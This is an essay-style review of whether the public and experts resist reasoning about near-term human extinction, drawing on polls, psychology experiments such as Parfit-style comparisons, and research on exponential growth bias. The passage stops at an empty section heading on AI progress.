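# Psychological resistance to reasoning about near-term human extinction

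## What the claim of resistance says

Many writers claim that both the public and experts show psychological resistance to reasoning about near-term human extinction. They mean that people give the possibility less thought or weight than their own evidence warrants, because the thought is unwelcome or hard to form. The idea goes back at least to writers on nuclear war, and campaigners now apply it mostly to artificial intelligence (AI). A typical case would be a woman of 35 who tells a pollster that AI may well destroy humanity in the next few decades, and in the same week pays into a pension she cannot draw until she is 67. Some would call that resistance, but she may also have answered loosely or have decent reasons to keep saving, and an observer would find it hard to tell these explanations apart.

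Human extinction here means the death of all human beings. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) distinguishes demographic extinction, in which the species disappears but perhaps not forever, from terminal extinction, in which it never returns, and final extinction, in which it also leaves no worthy successors. These differences matter little to someone hearing a warning, since she and everyone she knows would be dead in each case.

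A global catastrophe is a much wider category than extinction. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, define it loosely as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They count a pandemic that kills 10 million people but not an earthquake that kills 10,000, and they draw no sharp line between the two. About 799 of every 800 people now alive would survive such a pandemic, so we can learn little about what people think of extinction from their answers to questions about catastrophe. Much of the literature instead uses the term "existential risk", which covers extinction and also any permanent and drastic loss in the quality of life of intelligent beings that originated on Earth.

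A timeline is a forecast of when a technology or event will arrive. A useful timeline gives probabilities by date (say, 10% by 2030 and 40% by 2045), because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. But probabilities can also be more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once put 90% on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, and later called that statement gibberish in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). "Near-term" means within a few years to two or three decades, a span that most adults expect to live through.

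### Where a warning can fail

A warning changes what people do only if they notice it, believe it, respond to it emotionally, rank it against other concerns and act on it. People who speak of resistance often don't say which of these steps it affects.

Many people may never have noticed the risk of near-term extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) describes early experiments in which small changes of wording shifted lay people's views on how bad extinction would be. The researchers attributed this partly to the difficulty of the question and partly to most people having thought little about it before. An opinion formed on the spot for an experimenter is poor evidence that someone has been avoiding the subject.

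People can doubt warnings of human extinction because many others have predicted the end of the world and all of them have been wrong so far. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, acknowledges this record in its undated essay *The difficult psychology of existential risk*.

Calm alone does not show that a person has ranked a danger too low. Bryan Caplan, the economist who wrote the chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, illustrated this with some arithmetic on Econlib (2008). If seven billion people each face a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death, and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected cost is $70 billion. A book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing the risk would then be worth $70,000. But no sensible person, he added, loses sleep over a threat of that size to his own life. People who worry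 about AI put its danger far above one in a million, so they may well think it is worth losing some sleep over.

The pension saver may notice, believe and feel the warning but still not act, having found nothing useful to do about it. PauseAI compares that state to a cancer diagnosis. The group adds a difficulty outside the five steps, which is that the subject is hard to bring up because people fear ridicule. Someone convinced of the danger may keep quiet, and others then take her silence for unconcern.

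### The argument, premise by premise

Few writers set out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. The evidence warrants taking near-term extinction seriously.
2. Most people give it less thought or weight than that.
3. The shortfall comes from defence or distortion, and not from reasons.
4. So their disbelief should count for little, and those who issue warnings should design them around the defence.

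Each of these can fail separately. The evidence for the danger, for example, may be weak. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times report of September 2026, that systems able to escape a laboratory and kill millions are "very far away", and that he would worry about a virus instead. Many researchers disagree with him. But if he is right, people who ignore the danger are giving it roughly the weight it deserves, whatever their motives, and there is no shortfall in concern to explain.

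Showing that people give the risk too little weight requires a measure of the weight they give it. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, infers the probability implied by a government's spending by dividing what it spends on preventing a disaster (C) by what the disaster would cost (L), so P = C/L. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year against bioterrorism. Posner estimated that an attack that killed 100 million Americans would cost $1 quadrillion, which gives an implied probability of 1 in 500,000 a year, and he thought that too low. He added that spending more would still be wasteful if the $2 billion had already cut the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.01% and no further measure would help, however large the remaining expected loss.

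The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised a harder objection in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, his 2005 review of Posner's work for *Issues in Science and Technology*. He asked how we can know that we are doing too little about these risks when we do not know how big they are. The objection is stronger for private thought than for public budgets, since nobody has established how much attention extinction should get. Resistance also means responding less than one's *own* evidence warrants, so a person who has never met the arguments may be badly informed without resisting anything.

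Resistance has also been explained without appeal to psychological defence or distorted thinking, sometimes by people who take the danger seriously. *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, 2023), by an AI researcher with ten years in the field, concludes that experts stay silent mainly for cultural and historical reasons, including several cycles of hype that came to nothing. In *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, another researcher recalls that as late as 2018 getting academics to acknowledge the risk was "like pulling teeth", because they feared looking weird. He noticed an improvement after a public statement on AI and extinction in May 2023. Fear for one's reputation is no argument against the risk, but it is a different motive from avoiding the thought of death, and it seems to have eased when others spoke up.

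Bias could also make people more concerned about AI. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. He thinks AI attracts concern because people do not understand it or feel in control of it.

Even if most people do neglect a real danger for bad reasons, the campaigners' conclusion about their disbelief does not quite follow, because someone can be right by luck. The argument is also not detailed enough to support the conclusion about how to design warnings. A speaker might do well to soften the thought if it is unwelcome, but should make it vivid if it is hard to form, and that may make it more unwelcome.

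### How the claim developed

According to Torres, almost everyone in the West believed humanity was indestructible until the nineteenth century, when people began to doubt it. People could complain that others refused to think about extinction only once extinction seemed possible, and nuclear weapons made the complaint common. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton wrote about psychic numbing, and the foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume describes most people as having been in denial about the nuclear danger. Albert Szent-Györgyi, the discoverer of vitamin C, said he would risk his life for one suffering man, yet could talk impersonally about the destruction of great cities with a hundred million dead.

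Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) widened the subject to asteroid strikes, runaway reactions in particle accelerators, bioterrorism and abrupt climate change. Parson writes in *The Big One* (2007) that the worst cases of these four risks could end advanced civilization or worse. In a talk included in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), Posner spoke of an "imagination cost", saying that such hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously". His claim is that people find the thought hard to form, not that they flinch from it. In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, he denied that neglecting these hazards makes people irrational, since mental capacity is limited and the mind needs triggers to direct its attention.

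Much of his explanation concerns how officials and governments behave, not the public's psychology. In his 2008 chapter he points out that officials' careers seldom suffer when they fail to take precautions, that governments ignore whatever falls below a threshold of attention, and that small countries leave the cost to large ones. NASA, with a budget of over $10 billion a year, was spending $4 million of it on mapping dangerous asteroids. These factors can explain that figure even if nobody was afraid to think about asteroids.

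Yudkowsky's chapter appeared in the same volume and has had more influence on how people concerned with AI discuss the subject. Most of it applies well-known findings about judgment to large risks. People judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody remembers an extinction. Their concern also hardly grows with the numbers at stake, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In one study, three groups offered on average $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, respectively, from drowning in oil ponds.

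He also describes motivated scepticism, which is the closest the chapter comes to explaining how a psychological defence would work. People ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a conclusion they like, but whether it compels them to believe one they dislike.

Yudkowsky gives a long list of possible reasons why more people do not act, ending with the unpleasantness of extinction. He then adds one that does not depend on fear of death. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came into a room from under a door. When people sat alone, 75% left to report it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, someone reported it only 38% of the time, and a person seated with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. Everyone looked to the others for a sign that something was wrong while trying to appear calm. Selfishness cannot explain the failure to report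 the smoke, because the people in the room were themselves in danger.

He suggests only near the end of the chapter that extinction triggers a special way of thinking, a "separate magisterium" in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps the species does not deserve to survive. He calls this an anecdotal observation and says that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed yet. He also warns readers against using psychology as a weapon. He says anyone who suspects an opponent of bias should first show where the opponent has the facts wrong, and he questions whether the psychology matters if there are no factual errors. This warning is hard to reconcile with the advice to discount disbelief, though people who give that advice often draw on his chapter's list of biases.

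Later versions of the claim gave aversion to death a larger role, although Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, a summary of Bryan Walsh's book *End Times* (2019), still relied on availability, numbing and weak empathy with future people. PauseAI names denial and compartmentalization as the most important ways of coping with bad news about extinction, and says that critics who call the movement a cult or a conspiracy believe this mainly because it is comforting. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists a universal tendency to avoid reminders of mortality as the first psychological barrier, and recommends that campaigners talk about concrete harms instead.

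The campaigners' best testimony is probably from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, whom PauseAI quotes. He said he had not wanted to think too much about the danger, because it is hard to accept that decades of work might threaten humanity. This is one man's recollection, and it concerns pride in his work more than fear of death. Critics also offer a psychological explanation for the believers' views. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers fit every event into a story they have been telling for more than a decade. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, PauseAI's founder and a psychotherapist discussed these motives and warned readers that their own belief in the danger biased the conversation.

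### Reading the experiments

Fischhoff proposed a ranking for claims about psychology. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of all studies on a question, come first, followed by reviews by scientists, individual findings, essays by non-scientists, and partisan polemics. Most of the writing on resistance to reasoning about extinction belongs near the bottom. But psychologists have run many experiments on reminders of death and on distance in time, and judging those requires understanding a few statistical ideas.

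In a hypothetical experiment, a psychologist asks 100 people to write a few lines about their own death and another 100 to write about dental pain. She then asks everyone how willing they are, from 0 to 100, to read a report on human extinction. The first group averages 46 and the second 50, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group. The effect size *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, here 4/20 = 0.2, which is small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who wrote about death will be less willing about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the writing had made no difference.

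Researchers measure the link between two quantities, such as fear of death and interest in the report, with the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear link. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, so an *r* of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation. With two groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.1.

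Results from groups of 100 vary a lot by chance, so a result needs a *d* of about 0.28 to be statistically significant. This means that a gap at least that large would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were no effect. If the true effect is 0.1 and journals print only significant results, the published effects will be at least 0.28, nearly three times the true size. This is publication bias, and a meta-analysis that simply averages the published studies will also overestimate the effect.

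A psychologist who preregisters a study publicly posts her hypothesis, sample size and method of analysis before she collects any data, so that readers can tell if she tried five measures and reported only the one that worked. In a multi-laboratory replication, many teams run the same experiment and report every result. If the effect is similar everywhere, twenty laboratories with 200 people each could estimate the effect size *d* to within about 0.06, precisely enough to distinguish an effect of 0.2 from none.

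## What people already believe about extinction, and how they rank it

The second premise of the argument is that most people give near-term extinction less thought or weight than the evidence warrants. Nobody has established how much they ought to give it, as Fischhoff pointed out, but surveys can show how likely people think extinction is and what they would put ahead of it. Someone who pushes the thought away would presumably call it absurd when a pollster brings it up, and most people don't. (A survey can't show how often they think about extinction when no pollster is asking.)

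### Expecting the end of the world

In a survey of 1,409 American adults, 28.9% expected the world to end in their lifetime, according to Felton (2026) in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*. Billet, White and colleagues (2026) describe the survey in *End of world beliefs are common*. They developed its questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. They wanted a religiously diverse sample and surveyed Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so the share in the whole population may be somewhat different.

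Not all of these people expect extinction. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some expect the death of all humans, some the collapse or transformation of civilization, and some the destruction of the Earth by a comet or a solar flare. Believers who expect the righteous to live on in a restored world don't expect extinction in any of the senses that Torres distinguishes. The share who expect to see human extinction must therefore be below 28.9%, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

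The questionnaire measures five facets of these beliefs: how soon a person expects the end, whether humans will cause it, whether God or some other supernatural force will, how much influence the person has over it, and whether it will turn out to be good or bad. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk. The technological kind included artificial intelligence. Participants said how severe the risk was, how tolerable they found it, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions were devoting 10% of American GDP to the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and the social order.

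Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who thought the end was close saw the risk as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action. Those who expected humans to cause the end also saw more risk, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme action. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet adds that people who felt some personal control over the outcome were more willing to accept drastic measures. The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also supported extreme action more.

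These links held when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. They are only correlations, though, and endorsing martial law in a questionnaire has no consequences for the respondent. Even so, people who expected the end soon gave more support to action, whereas some earlier research had suggested that such people stop caring about the future, which would predict less support. Only the belief that God will bring about the end was associated with less support, and that belief concerns who controls events and need not involve fear of death.

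In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet says that fear of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change, which is hard to reconcile with his main result. If dread does have this effect, the effect probably depends on something else, such as whether people think their actions will matter.

### What polls on AI find

Poll results about AI and extinction vary widely with the question. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American citizens chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Only 16% chose robots or AI. Some answers were probably jokes, since 3% chose a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion.

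Two months later, in October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 adults. Android Central reported that most of them thought AI would surpass ordinary people and might one day destroy humanity. The two results are compatible, because someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity may still think nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more likely, and selecting those would use up her three choices.

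Since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. It rose from 42% to 61% of liberals, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Aversion to the thought of death can hardly explain this difference, because both groups presumably have it.

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September 2026, while warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were in the news. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found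 that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

Americans worry more about other things, though. In an undated YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, but only 14% were very concerned. Far more were concerned about technology's effect on the spread of misinformation (84%) and on personal privacy (83%). Respondents to both the Quinnipiac poll and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried more about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 71% were concerned about being able to afford groceries, and 38% of them were very concerned.

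People who see a risk also don't always want the remedy that campaigners propose. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% wanted development to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, at least 15% of respondents saw such a risk without favouring a pause. Some of them may doubt that a pause would work. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

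None of these percentages refers to a specific date. A person who says AI will destroy humanity may be thinking of 2030 or 2300, so the polls are weak evidence of when the public expects extinction.

### Likely, bad and preventable

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report five studies they ran between July 2022 and March 2024 with people recruited online. In the first, 185 Americans estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct in the next 100 years. Their median answer was 5%, close to the median of 6% for this century in another survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk. The average was 20%, because some participants gave very high numbers.

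In February 2023 the researchers put a similar question to people in China. After they excluded 59 of the 202 recruits for failing an attention check, the median answer among the remaining 143 was 15%. They had expected Chinese participants to be less worried than Americans, but the difference between the two countries was not statistically significant. In both countries about three-quarters of participants put the chance at 1% or more.

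People seem much less worried about extinction when researchers ask them when it will happen. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues cite, only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less. This need not contradict the newer result. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century may still think humanity will most likely last for thousands of years, and will seem to see no danger if a pollster asks only for a date.

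In each of the three surveys, 66% to 70% of participants said that extinction would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. The people Yudkowsky heard say that the species may not deserve to survive therefore seem to be a small minority, but another fifth to a quarter of participants were willing to say that extinction would not be bad.

In the first study, 92% of participants also said that humanity could act to reduce the risk at least slightly. A later group rated how much different actors could do, on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave governments 5.8, companies 4.9 and typical citizens 3.0. The woman with the pension may likewise think that governments can reduce the danger and that she can't. If so, her saving for retirement is weak evidence of how seriously she takes it.

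### Where extinction comes in the ranking

People give a very high priority to preventing extinction when the question mentions nothing else. In the first American study, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%.

The same people then said how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve that highest priority. The median answer was 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese participants. For 71% of the Americans, the required likelihood was higher than their own estimate of the risk, which implies that extinction should not be the highest priority. Since 63% had agreed that it should be, at least 34% must have contradicted themselves. It's hard to say which answer they meant, and perhaps many of them had no settled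 view.

In March 2024 another 251 Americans ranked eight issues from most important (1) to least important (8). Extinction came sixth. The average ranks were as follows:

| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.6 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.8 |
| Improving education | 3.5 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.2 |
| Improving law and order | 5.1 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.3 |
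| Improving transportation | 5.9 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.7 |

Extinction ranked sixth overall, but participants disagreed so much that this does not describe most individuals' rankings well. The standard deviation for extinction was 2.7 places, the largest of the eight items, whereas random placement would have produced only 2.3. A spread that large is possible only if many people put extinction near the bottom and a good number put it near the top.

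The wording of the list may also have mattered. Only two of the eight items were worded as reducing risks, and they ranked sixth and last. The others describe conditions that people can already see, such as poverty and homelessness. Participants may have generally preferred fixing existing problems to preventing possible ones, in which case extinction's low rank needs no explanation specific to extinction.

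An older study found a different order. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans how important it was to fund work against extinction compared with other areas of government, such as education, health care and social security. The average answer was 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equally important and higher numbers favoured the work against extinction. These participants had already been answering questions about extinction and their moral obligation to prevent it, whereas the later group saw it as one item in a list of eight. People's priorities seem to depend a good deal on what the researcher has just made them think about.

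### Two attempts to change the ranking

A person might rank extinction too low because she doesn't take in how many people it would kill. This would be scope insensitivity, which also appeared in a study where people offered only a tenth more money to save a hundred times as many oil-soaked birds. A common explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Someone who pictures one or two deaths when she hears of a catastrophe would likewise respond to eight billion deaths much as she would to a million.

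Coleman and colleagues tried to correct for this in an experiment with 1,000 Americans in January 2023. Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. They then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The other half answered only the second question. The researchers expected the comparison to help people grasp the larger number.

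The median required likelihood for extinction was 20% without the question about the city and 9.5% with it, so the question did have some effect. But 9.5% is still very high if the number of deaths is what counts, because the world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. Suppose a participant said the city's destruction would have to be 100% certain before preventing it became the highest priority. If she went by expected deaths alone, she should require only a 0.0125% chance of extinction, because each risk would then amount to a million expected deaths. The median answer is 760 times as high.

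Afterwards, everyone rated how they would divide limited resources between extinction and five other issues, from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk). The average was 0.54 among people who had not been asked about the city and 0.64 among those who had. This difference (*d* = 0.07) is small enough to be due to chance, and with 500 people in each group, a true effect of more than about 0.2 is unlikely. People asked about the city had set a lower threshold for extinction, but they did not clearly give it more priority.

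In a further experiment with 568 Americans in March 2023, the researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching some participants to calculate expected value by multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it is. These participants worked through examples, such as why it is worthwhile to prepare for a volcanic eruption that probably won't happen but could kill thousands. After 85% of them got at least two of three practice problems right, the researchers told the group to use the method on the questions about extinction.

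The training did not change the ranking either. The average was −0.68 without training and −0.69 with it, and the median required likelihood hardly changed. But the median estimate of the risk fell from 12% to 5%, so more of the trained participants thought extinction was too unlikely to come first. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make people more concerned by teaching them to reason about probabilities. The fact that 15 minutes of practice more than halved the median also suggests that people don't hold these estimates very firmly.

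Coleman and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The participants may not have known how to apply the method to extinction, they may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or their priorities may be relatively fixed. Relatively fixed priorities would fit the results of each experiment, but not the difference between them. The average participant slightly favoured work against extinction in January (+0.54) and slightly favoured the other issues in March (−0.68). The two groups came from the same recruitment platform and used the same scale, but the order of the questions differed. That, or something like it, apparently shifted the average by more than a point, although neither of the deliberate interventions had any clear effect.

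The researchers acknowledge other limits. They did not examine in depth whether participants think it more important to relieve present suffering than to protect the future. They asked about extinction in general, and people might respond differently to a specific cause such as AI or nuclear war. They asked whether the risk could be reduced, but not whether anyone could find a good way to reduce it or whether extinction was inevitable in the long run. Participants may not have said what they really believed. The fieldwork also ended in March 2024, more than two years before the polls of September 2026, so extinction might rank higher today.

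### Parfit's comparison

Another explanation for the low ranking is that people see extinction as just one more very large disaster. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way of testing this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Everyone should agree that each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. If we count deaths, that is right, because 99 times as many people die in that step as in the next. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilization might go on for vastly longer than the few thousand years it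 has lasted so far, while the second would leave nobody to rebuild it.

Schubert and colleagues gave a version of the comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the deaths in the second outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. The lower figure also makes it easier to agree with Parfit, because the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead involves only four times as many deaths as the step from 80% to 100%. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater. The researchers describe those who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

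Only 23% of the British participants who read the plain version found extinction uniquely bad. Others read one of four altered versions. In one, the catastrophe struck zebras instead of humans, and in another, it made people sterile but killed nobody. The third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, humanity would have an extremely long and happy future, without war, crime or depression, even after a catastrophe that killed 80% of people. The table shows the results for each group.

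| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The researchers conclude that people focus on the victims. More people think about the loss of the species when the victims are animals or when nobody dies. The evidence is weaker for sterility than for zebras, because the difference between the sterility version and the plain version was not statistically significant in the American sample.

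A few sentences about the long term roughly doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. This is easier to explain if people had not thought about the long term than if they had been avoiding the thought because they could not bear it. The reminder may also have worked partly as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, since it included an instruction in bold type to consider the long-term consequences. Even so, half of the British participants and most of the Americans who read it did not find extinction uniquely bad.

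The results for the happy future suggest that much of the disagreement with Parfit is about what the future will be like. In the first study by Schubert and colleagues, the average participant expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (*r* = 0.51). Someone who expects wars and misery to continue may be too pessimistic, but given that expectation, she has less reason to think that losing the future would be an enormous further loss.

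People who have made preventing such disasters their main cause answer differently. The researchers recruited 71 of them through a newsletter and social media groups. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86% of the 28 who read the plain version found extinction uniquely bad, as did 95% of the 37 who read the version promising a happy future. Campaigners who say that the whole human future is at stake may therefore misjudge their audience, since most people need a prompt to see why that should matter more than the deaths.

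### A mistake or a moral view?

A warning can fail because people don't notice it, don't believe it, aren't moved by it, don't rank it highly or don't act on it. The surveys suggest that low ranking is the biggest of these problems. Most people accept that there is a real chance of extinction, think it would be bad and tell pollsters they are concerned, but they want society to deal with healthcare and poverty first. They may also be less likely to act because they think individual citizens can do little.

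Disagreement with Parfit can't be the main reason for this ranking when the danger is near. Extinction in the next few decades would kill nearly everyone now alive. With eight billion people, a 5% chance of that means 400 million expected deaths, so even someone who cares nothing for future generations has a very strong reason to prevent it.

She could still put healthcare first without making a mistake. She may think that more money would cure many patients but do very little to prevent extinction, which is Posner's point about spending on bioterrorism. She may also believe that society owes more to people who are suffering now than to people who might die in a disaster that will probably not happen. Teaching her to multiply probabilities by deaths would not refute that moral view. Coleman and colleagues use expected value as a benchmark but note other theories of rational choice, some of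 which are more cautious about catastrophes and would probably rank extinction higher.

But a moral view can't explain why at least a third of the first group said that extinction should be the highest priority and then set a required likelihood above their own estimate, or why thinking about a city first halved the required likelihood. The city doesn't change what extinction would involve, so people with a considered view about present suffering would give much the same answer with or without it. For many participants, the better explanation is probably that they had never thought about the question and that eight billion deaths are hard to imagine. That is resistance only in the weaker sense that the thought is hard to form. None of these studies measured whether the thought was also unwelcome.

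## Why fast technological change is hard to judge

Even without fear, people can also underrate a danger because they misjudge how soon it will arrive. The best evidence comes from experiments on exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same percentage in each period and so doubles at regular intervals. Most people greatly underestimate such growth, often because they extend it in a nearly straight line. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias.

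### Extending growth in a straight line

*Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes a classic experiment that Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975. Participants saw an index of air pollution that was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1970 to 1974. Some predicted the index for 1979, and others predicted when it would reach 25,000 if nobody did anything to stop it. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so it would reach about 22,000 in 1979. In some versions of the experiment, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. They did no better with a graph or when they estimated each year in turn.

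Hanjo Hamann later pointed out that the numbers were not exactly exponential and that pollution need not grow exponentially, so participants could have made other assumptions about the future. Teichman and Zamir accept the criticism but note that many later studies with different designs have found the same bias.

Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a model that Timmers and Wagenaar restate in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If a quantity multiplies by e^b each year, people act as if it multiplied by αe^(βb), where b is the growth rate, β is the share of that rate they take into account, and α reflects their general willingness to give large numbers. A perfect extrapolation has α = β = 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. In the pollution example b = 1, so a person with β = 0.2 and α = 1 would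 expect growth of 22% a year instead of 172%. They would predict about 400 for 1979, less than the 613 they would get by adding the last year's gain again each year.

More data can make forecasts of exponential growth worse. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes an experiment in which Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same rise as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers made predictions about a third as large as those of students who saw three. The researchers concluded that seeing a few widely spaced numbers makes people more willing to predict a large figure, but no more sensitive to growth. If so, someone who hears about each small improvement in AI may expect less progress than someone who only compares today's systems with those of three years ago.

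People predict exponential decline much better than exponential growth. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students series that shrank exponentially, about a quarter of those who made numerical predictions got them right. The researchers suggest that people might find population growth, for example, easier to grasp as a fall in square miles per person. The difficulty also seems specific to curves. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) reports that its 521 participants extended straight lines accurately.

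### Savings and epidemics

People underestimate compound interest, and fear of death can't explain why. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to ten questions about investments. Participants answered online and could use calculators or ask friends for help. The researchers estimated each person's accuracy, where 0 means ignoring compounding and 1 means accounting for it correctly. About a third scored 0, the median was 0.6, and 96% scored below 1.

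In their model, a person who invests one dollar for T years at interest rate i expects to have (1 + ai)^T + (1 − a)iT. Suppose the 35-year-old woman puts $1,000 into her pension at 7% a year. After 32 years, that $1,000 will be worth about $8,700. If she ignores compounding, she will add $70 for each year and expect $3,240. With the median score, she would expect about $4,600.

People with less bias had also saved more. A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 55% to 90% more in assets, after the researchers controlled for income, education, age and other factors. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) also reported that more biased households borrow more and save less. These are correlations, but they suggest that the error isn't confined to laboratory puzzles.

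People also underestimate exponential growth when it endangers their lives. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first study, participants estimated the total number of cases for each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They were estimating past totals, so they can't have been allowing for a future slowdown.

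In the third study, participants read the current number of cases and learned that it doubled every three days. They then estimated the number 15 days later, when five doublings would have made it 32 times as large. Some participants first estimated the number at four points in between, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the final number, and they were more supportive of social distancing. Four extra questions would probably not have made so much difference if people had been shutting out a frightening thought.

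Motives may still play some part. In the first study, conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this difference with President Trump's remarks playing down the virus, and Teichman and Zamir suggest that people's tendency to reason towards conclusions they like could explain it. But liberals underestimated the growth too, and Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, found that German students had a similarly strong bias eight months into the pandemic and that a simple lesson reduced it.

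Knowing about the bias isn't enough to prevent it. In an experiment reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% to 91% of participants, depending on the wording, expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, but then underestimated it themselves. Participants made smaller errors when given a doubling time instead of a daily growth rate. Graphs with a logarithmic scale, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line, can also help, according to *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*.

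### How fast AI is improving

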